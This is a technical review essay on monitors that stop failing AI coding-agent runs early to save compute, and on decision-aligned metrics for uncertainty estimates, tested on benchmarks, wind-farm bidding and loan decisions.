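Opus 5 saves the least money of the three monitors on Pro with Sonnet, but it remains worth using at the highest solve values. The Qwen3-8B monitor saves more than Opus 5 but loses 13 more solves, so it is the better choice only if a solve is worth less than about 2.2 times its average cost, or roughly $9 at the study's prices. Above that value, Opus 5, which also ranks failures best, makes the better decisions.

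For a single run, the counterpart of Chow's rule is to stop when

chance of success < remaining cost / value of a solve

StopLoss saved $0.225 by stopping one failed run on SymPy, a mathematics library. If a fix is worth $5, that stop was justified only if the run had less than a 4.5% chance of success. Few detectors can support such a confident judgment, and StopLoss's scores are not calibrated probabilities. It gave a score of 0.955 to a scikit-learn run whose agent was struggling with a stuck terminal, and that run later passed its tests.

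False stops may do less harm than these figures suggest, because agents often keep working long after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested the code after every step of coding agents' runs. In its main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct fix, and the agents spent most of those steps checking their work. StopLoss counts every stopped run as unsolved, but some of those runs may already have contained a correct fix. An operator could recover these fixes by keeping and testing the code from stopped runs.

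The finding also suggests stopping agents that have already finished the work. A perfect detector of finished work would have saved those extra steps without losing any solves. It would also have gained a few, because in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and never repaired it. But Cim and colleagues identified correct fixes with the benchmark's hidden tests, which an operator doesn't have.

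### Starting again after a stop

An operator who hopes to recover lost solves by restarting the task needs a detector that can tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, because a fresh attempt at a hopeless task will probably fail too. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 147,002 coding runs by open-weight models, including many repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the paper's monitors ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. In the largest dataset, the AUROC reached 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

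They then simulated stopping low-scoring runs at 20,000 tokens and restarting them, with one token limit covering both attempts. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of tasks without restarts. When the monitor restarted the lower-scoring half of its runs, the agent solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Across 224 combinations of agents, limits and thresholds, letting runs continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 and tied with restarting in seven. In the remaining combination, restarting solved less than 0.01 percentage points more tasks but used more tokens.

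A weaker baseline, restarting the same number of runs at random, would have hidden this. Compared with that baseline, the monitor raised the share of solved tasks by up to 2.0 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks, and very little from picking the worse attempt at a given task. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an operator could filter out hard tasks before the run starts, without first using 20,000 tokens.

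Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly found in simulations that early stopping became worthwhile only when AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Setting each task's budget in advance worked better than stopping runs.

Restarts may work better if they keep the agent's earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that can pass the edits from a stopped run to the next attempt. With one model, passing on the edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

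### Setting a limit on lost successes

Ruan and colleagues let the operator choose the share of successful runs to keep, then maximize the saving within that limit. Their detector has a probe with its own threshold at each of the agent's first six rounds. They search 46,656 combinations to decide how many false stops to allow at each round. This lets the detector wait until failures become predictable, which happened in the first round for some agents and after the second for others.

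The best result came from Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the detector saved 60.2% of tokens, compared with 40.1% for the best single check. The table compares the detector's targets using the calculation from the StopLoss results, on the assumption that the detector hits each target exactly and takes no compute to run.

| Target for successful runs kept | Tokens saved | Change in tokens per retained solve | Best target if a solve is worth |
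|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60.2% | −56% | less than 1.8 times its average cost |
| 92% | 56.6% | −53% | 1.8 to 3.9 times |
| 95% | 45.0% | −42% | 3.9 to 6.7 times |
| 97% | 31.6% | −29% | 6.7 to 10.5 times |

Choosing by cost per retained solve would always lead to the loosest target, but an operator who values solves highly should choose a stricter one. The boundaries are approximate because savings varied by 7 to 15 percentage points between random splits of the data.

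Guaranteeing that a detector meets its target requires a further test on new runs. In a separate check on the same game, the detector kept less than 90% of successful runs in four of 20 splits, even though the search had aimed for 92%. A 95% target needs at least 59 successful runs with no false stops, the same minimum as for Gao's 5% cap on false alarms. A 99% target needs 299. By the same standard, StopLoss's 90 calibration runs, with four stops allowed, could support a guarantee of keeping about 90% of successful runs at most, and only on similar tasks.

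Ruan and colleagues' probes also need access to the agent's internal activations, which rules out most commercial models. They may partly detect task difficulty, as other early monitors do.

### Asking the agent for a forecast

A monitor needs no training if the agent can predict its own failure. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed finished runs to the models that had produced them and asked them, at each turn, to estimate how much more of their budget they would need or declare the task impossible. Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The saving across all runs would be smaller. If failed runs used 40% of all tokens, saving half of theirs would lower the total by only 20%. These figures also exclude the tokens used to produce the forecasts.

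The paper's false-stop rates, between 2.2% and 6.6%, are hard to compare with StopLoss's because they are calculated per forecast instead of per run. They also appear to include forecasts from failed runs in the total, which would lower the rates. In the warehouse simulation, GPT-5.2 wrongly declared the target impossible in 176 forecasts, a reported rate of 13.8%. Each run had ten forecasts, so these errors must come from at least 18 of the 64 runs that could have met their target, which is a false-stop rate of at least 28% per run.

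In the SWE-bench forecasts that Lin and colleagues sampled, none of the five models declared a successful run impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have saved about half the tokens in its failed runs. These results are promising, but each model had only 64 runs, and the sample left out many turns at which a false stop could have occurred.

Across the benchmarks, the models usually recognized failure late. In failed runs, they still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The evidence of failure may also come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three large models rate how relevant each turn in dialogues and agent runs was to the final failure. On average, the first highly relevant turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through.

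Baidya and colleagues therefore trained a stopping rule, α-STOP, to decide at each turn whether to raise an alert or wait for more evidence. It maximizes

α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay

The operator can change α without retraining, and a higher value generally makes the rule wait longer. To compare methods, the paper measures the area covered by their combinations of accuracy and earliness. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a large-model monitor had the highest peak accuracy, 96.6% compared with 94.3% for α-STOP. But α-STOP covered more area, 0.896 compared with 0.846, because it did better when alerts had to come early. It also cost about $0.000008 per decision, compared with $0.03 for a monitor based on GPT-5.2.

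An operator who has chosen one trade-off between accuracy and delay still needs the result at that setting. The objective also weights a false alert and a missed failure equally, which suits few coding agents. An average Luna run on Verified cost about 7 cents, so if a fix is worth $5, a false stop is about 75 times as bad as paying for a failed run at that price.

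## Wind-power bids and loans: testing metrics against money earned

The right moment to stop a coding agent depends on what a fix is worth, which its operator may know roughly. Researchers who publish a general comparison of detectors have no such figure, so they report metrics that aren't tied to any particular decision. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) asked whether those metrics rank models by the value of the decisions the models lead to. They proved that several metrics can't do so reliably, proposed replacements, and tested old and new metrics on benchmark datasets, a wind farm's bids and two kinds of loans. The main proof is sound, but it covers only some deferral rules, and the wind-farm result is weaker than the paper suggests.

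### Decision-alignment

The classification models predict the probability of an event, such as a loan default, and someone acts when that probability is high enough. An error detector can be treated the same way, with a wrong answer as the event and a review as the action. A needless review costs *c*, a missed error costs 1 − *c*, and correct decisions cost nothing. The two costs can be scaled to add up to one because only their ratio affects the decision. By Chow's rule, the operator should review an answer when its predicted probability of error exceeds *c*. If the reviewer is perfect, *c* equals the cost of a review divided by the loss from a missed error.

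Schneider and colleagues call a metric decision-aligned if some weighting of the possible costs makes the following true for every set of predictions:

*h*(metric) = total cost at *c*, averaged over all *c* with weights π(*c*)

Here *h* is an increasing function that may depend on the true outcomes but not on the predictions, so the metric has to rank any two detectors exactly as their average cost would, including ties.

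### The separability argument

Calibration and ranking metrics fail this test under the price rule, whatever the weighting. The proof has three steps.

1. At a fixed *c*, each answer adds its own cost to the total. That cost depends only on the answer's stated chance of error and on whether it is wrong.
2. Averaging over different values of *c* preserves this. Changing one answer's score therefore changes the average total by the same amount, whatever the scores of the other answers.
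3. A decision-aligned metric ranks predictions as the average total does. If a change to one answer improves the metric alongside one set of other scores, it must improve it alongside every other set.

Expected calibration error breaks this rule. Suppose four answers, one of them wrong, have stated chances of error between 20% and 30% and so share a bin. The detector then raises the stated chance for one of the correct answers from 22% to 28%.

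| Stated chance of error for each of the other three | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0 | 0.015 |
| 24% | 0.015 | 0 |

The same change makes ECE worse in the first row and better in the second. It never helps an operator, because it causes a needless review if the threshold is between 22% and 28% and otherwise makes no difference. No weighting of costs makes ECE consistent with these effects.

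AUROC fails more mildly. Suppose there is one wrong answer and one correct one, and the wrong answer's error score rises from 30% to 60%. If the correct answer's score is 50%, AUROC jumps from 0 to 1. If it is 10%, AUROC stays at 1. But an operator with a threshold of 40% catches one more error in both cases. AURC also fails, because the weight it gives an error depends on how many outputs the operator accepts before it.

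*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2009 result by Hand to make the problem with AUROC more concrete. When a detector's probabilities are accurate, AUROC corresponds to an average cost, but the weights in that average come from the detector's own scores. For detector A from the running example, 95% of the weight falls on costs at which a missed error is 19 times as bad as a review. For detector B, 40% falls on costs at which a missed error is four times as bad as a review, and the other 60% falls on the case where a review costs nothing. AUROC therefore evaluates the two detectors under different costs.

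### Costs implicit in accuracy, the Brier score and log loss

Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss are decision-aligned with yes/no decisions. Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts when the detector labels an answer as wrong if it puts the probability of error above 50%. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to what actually happened.

The Brier score corresponds to equal weight on every *c*. Let *f* be an answer's stated chance of error. If the answer is correct, it gets a needless review whenever *c* is below *f*. With a weight of 2 throughout, the cost adds up to

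∫₀ᶠ 2*c* d*c* = *f*²

If the answer is wrong, the operator misses it whenever *c* is above *f*, and the same calculation gives (1 − *f*)². These are the squared errors that the Brier score averages. Replacing the weight of 2 with 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)) gives −ln(1 − *f*) and −ln(*f*), which is log loss. (The Behavioral Alignment Score corresponds to a weight of 1/*c*.)

| Metric | Weight on *c* | What this means for a missed error |
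|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All at 0.5 | It is exactly twice as bad as a review |
| Brier score | Equal | 90% of the weight is on errors less than ten times as bad as a review |
| Log loss | 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)) | 10 to 100 times as bad gets about as much weight as 100 to 1,000 times |

Schneider and colleagues call all three assumptions pathological. They object that log loss gives unlimited weight to extreme costs, where one kind of mistake costs almost nothing and always acting, or never acting, would do nearly as well. Flores and colleagues accept the mathematics but think this emphasis may be desirable when one kind of error is far worse than the other.

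Flores and colleagues' argument has some merit for high-stakes deferral. If a missed error is 500 times as bad as a review, a wrong answer gets reviewed when the detector gives it a 1% chance of being wrong, but is missed when the detector gives it 0.1%. Between those two cases, the Brier score for that answer barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998, while log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. But log loss gives as much weight to the opposite extreme, where a review is almost as bad as the error it prevents.

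Few papers use the Brier score or log loss to compare classifiers. Flores and colleagues had a language model record the metrics used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

### Prior-weighted utility

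Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the cost assumption openly. A researcher picks a type of decision, picks a weighting over plausible costs, and averages the resulting utility. They call this average prior-weighted utility. Their default weighting for yes/no decisions peaks at *c* = 0.1, and its middle 90% runs from 0.033 to 0.364, so a missed error is between about 2.7 and 30 times as bad as a review. They chose the weighting before running their experiments and advise against tuning the weighting on labelled data, since that could select whichever costs make a particular model look best.

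Flores and colleagues have a simpler version, which restricts the Brier score to a range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) instead learns a scoring rule from data to match a known task.

The choice of range can affect which detector ranks higher. The table compares detectors A and B, assuming that both output accurate probabilities. The last two rows give the average cost per answer.

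| Metric | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.83 | B |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 95% | 90% | A |
| Brier score | 0.047 | 0.075 | A |
| Log loss | 0.196 | 0.225 | A |
| Default weighting | 0.040 | 0.044 | A |
| Missed error 10 to 20 times as bad as a review | 0.046 | 0.023 | B |

The two detectors score close together under the default weighting because they do equally well when a missed error is seven times as bad as a review, and about half of the default weight lies on each side of that point. An operator whose missed errors are 10 to 20 times as bad as a review would lose about half as much with B, even though A scores better on accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and the default weighting.

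### Ten models on benchmark datasets

To test the metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten classification models on each of five datasets, and ten regression models, which predict a number, on each of five others. The classifiers supported yes/no decisions. The regression models could make a prediction and receive a penalty equal to its squared error, or abstain and receive a fixed penalty. They abstained when their estimate of the expected squared error was above the fixed penalty.

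The study ranked the models by each metric and by the utility of their decisions, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for unrelated rankings. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order, although the paper says 80%. The table gives medians over 100 repeats. For regression, AURC uses squared error, and for AUROC, a prediction is wrong if it is more than 10% off.

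| Decision | Dataset | Log loss | ECE | AURC | AUROC | Prior-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| | Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| | Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.80 |
| | Sonar | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Predict or abstain | Air quality | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
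| | Car fuel use | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.79 |
| | Energy efficiency | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.88 | −0.43 | 0.92 |
| | Power plant | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| | Wine quality | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Prior-weighted utility came first in every row, but it had a large built-in advantage because the study drew the costs for its decisions from the same distribution that the metric averages over.

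The bank marketing results show that a metric can fail strict alignment and still be useful. AURC and AUROC matched the decisions better than log loss did, although only log loss is decision-aligned there. Alignment requires a metric to rank every conceivable set of predictions correctly, which is much harder than ranking ten real models.

AUROC's negative values probably arise because the models differ in accuracy, which AUROC ignores. Log loss also does badly on some regression tasks. It is aligned with abstention only if all prices and variances stay above some minimum, and even then it puts most of its weight on the cheapest abstentions.

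Schneider and colleagues also tested the metric with wrong cost assumptions. They kept the default weighting, which peaks at *c* = 0.1, but drew the actual costs from distributions that peak at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Agreement fell only slightly, and the metric stayed among the best. This is reassuring for comparisons of ten quite different models, but less so for two close competitors with different strengths, such as A and B, whose order depends on the range.

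### Bidding wind power

The wind-farm study used market prices instead of these artificial costs. A wind farm sells its electricity a day ahead, based on a forecast of each hour's production. If it produces more or less than it sold, it settles the difference at a balancing price that nobody knows when the bids are due. Schneider and colleagues took their bidding rule from *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025). They describe it as selective prediction, in which the operator bids only when the forecast is certain enough.

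The wind-power study trained its ten regression models on a Belgian wind farm's data from June to November 2024 and simulated the bids for every hour of December. It then compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by money earned, redrawing the days of the month at random 100 times.

| Metric | Median agreement with profit | 5th to 95th percentile | Share of model pairs in the same order |
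|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 | 38% |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 | 42% |
| AURC | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 | 53% |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 | 54% |
| Prior-weighted utility, abstention | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 | 58% |
| Prior-weighted utility, selecting the top few | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 | 58% |

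In this sample, choosing between two models by calibration error would have done worse than tossing a coin, and choosing by the new metrics would have done slightly better. The paper calls the new metrics' agreement stable and positive, but every range in the table includes zero, so one month of bids isn't enough to show that any of these metrics helps.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty of the forecasts affected the bids. Bruninx and colleagues derive the following rule, with bids kept between zero and the farm's capacity:

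bid = forecast + Δ if the expected day-ahead price is above the expected balancing price, otherwise forecast − Δ

Δ = √(risk limit − forecast variance)

With a fixed risk limit, greater uncertainty makes Δ smaller, which moves the bid towards the forecast, not towards zero. Schneider and colleagues set the limit at the forecast variance plus 1% of the squared gap between capacity and forecast. The variance cancels out, so Δ is always a tenth of the gap. A farm with a capacity of 100 megawatts and a forecast of 40 would bid either 46 or 34, however uncertain the forecast. It would bid zero only if the forecast was below about 9 megawatts. If the study applied the formulas as written, profits depended on the forecasts but not on their stated uncertainty. That could explain why uncertainty metrics predicted profit so poorly.

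Even the profit figures depend on assumptions about how a farm's bids affect prices. Bruninx and colleagues simulated an offshore farm's bids over the first half of 2024. With historical balancing prices, bolder bids earned more. When the simulation included the effect of the farm's own bids on the balancing price, the boldest strategy made substantial losses, but a strategy with a moderate risk limit still earned more than bidding the forecast. Schneider and colleagues' profit formula leaves out this effect, though that should matter less because their bids deviate less from the forecast.

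### Credit approval and small loans

The credit study is closer to the price rule, but with a different price for every case. A lender that approves a customer who later defaults loses 75% of the credit line. If it turns away a good customer, it loses the profit on that loan, minus the expected gain from lending to someone else. Each customer therefore has their own threshold. Averaged over two datasets, the prior-weighted metric for yes/no decisions agreed best with the lender's results. One dataset's thresholds were very different from those the metric assumed, so the study provides better evidence than the benchmark tests do that the default weighting can work outside its intended range.

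The other study simulated an investor with 15,000 to lend to individual borrowers. The investor funded those with the highest predicted chance of repaying until the money ran out. The study included only the riskier loan grades, because the task would otherwise have been too easy. The prior-weighted metric for selecting the top few cases came second, behind a metric that wasn't designed for the task.

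### Review budgets and adjusted thresholds

The investor's problem resembles a fixed review budget, and the separability argument doesn't apply to either. With a fixed budget, whether an answer gets reviewed depends on how many others have higher scores, so the answers don't contribute to the total independently.

Schneider and colleagues also prove that none of the conventional metrics they studied is aligned with selecting the top *k* cases. For most of these metrics, their proof uses a test set with no positive cases, where every selection scores zero but the metrics still vary with the predictions. However, the AUROC in their proof measures how well a classifier's uncertainty identifies its own wrong yes/no predictions, not how well its predicted probabilities rank the positive cases, which is what matters when selecting the top *k*.

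For an error detector, the positive cases are the wrong answers, and the AUROC of its scores is decision-aligned with review budgets if every budget is equally likely and every caught error is worth the same. This follows from Gulati and Wunder's identity, which shows that AUROC ranks detectors by average error recall when they score the same answers. Flores and colleagues similarly recommend AUROC when the quota size is uncertain, and precision or recall at the quota when it is known.

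The separability argument also assumes that operators use the stated probabilities without correcting them. An operator who sets the threshold using labelled answers can correct for a detector that understates every risk. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold amounts to recalibrating the scores. Because that threshold depends on all the labelled answers, one answer's effect on the total cost depends on the others, even under the price rule. The proof therefore doesn't rule out ranking metrics for this operator.

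### Likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

The best detector can also change with the reason for deferral. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared uncertainty scores calculated from a group of models, or from several random variations of one model. Total uncertainty is how unsure the group's averaged prediction is. Part of it comes from ambiguity in the data, which more training data can't remove. The rest comes from the models' lack of knowledge, which appears as disagreement within the group. The study calculated the total and each of its two parts in three ways, giving nine scores.

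For selective prediction, the best score in theory is total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss that the operator uses to count mistakes, because ranking outputs from lowest to highest expected loss gives the best expected AURC. When each output counts as either right or wrong, this score is one minus the probability of the most likely class. On a dataset of forest types, it had the best AURC of the nine scores, at 0.204. Mutual information, a common measure of disagreement within the group, had the worst, at 0.276.

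Mutual information did best at detecting unfamiliar images. With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it separated that dataset's images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.776 for a score that counted only disagreement about the most likely class. Mutual information also led in every other combination of dataset and method, although on this task the study compared it only with other measures of disagreement.

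The two tasks differ because a familiar input can still be ambiguous. If every network gives a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, half of the answers to such photographs will be wrong. Mutual information would not flag these errors, because it is zero when the networks agree.

Hofman and colleagues caution that results for unfamiliar inputs depend on how the test is built. For one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the AUROC of mutual information ranged from 0.711 to 0.969 across four sets of unfamiliar images. An operator therefore needs to test the detector on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system is likely to receive.
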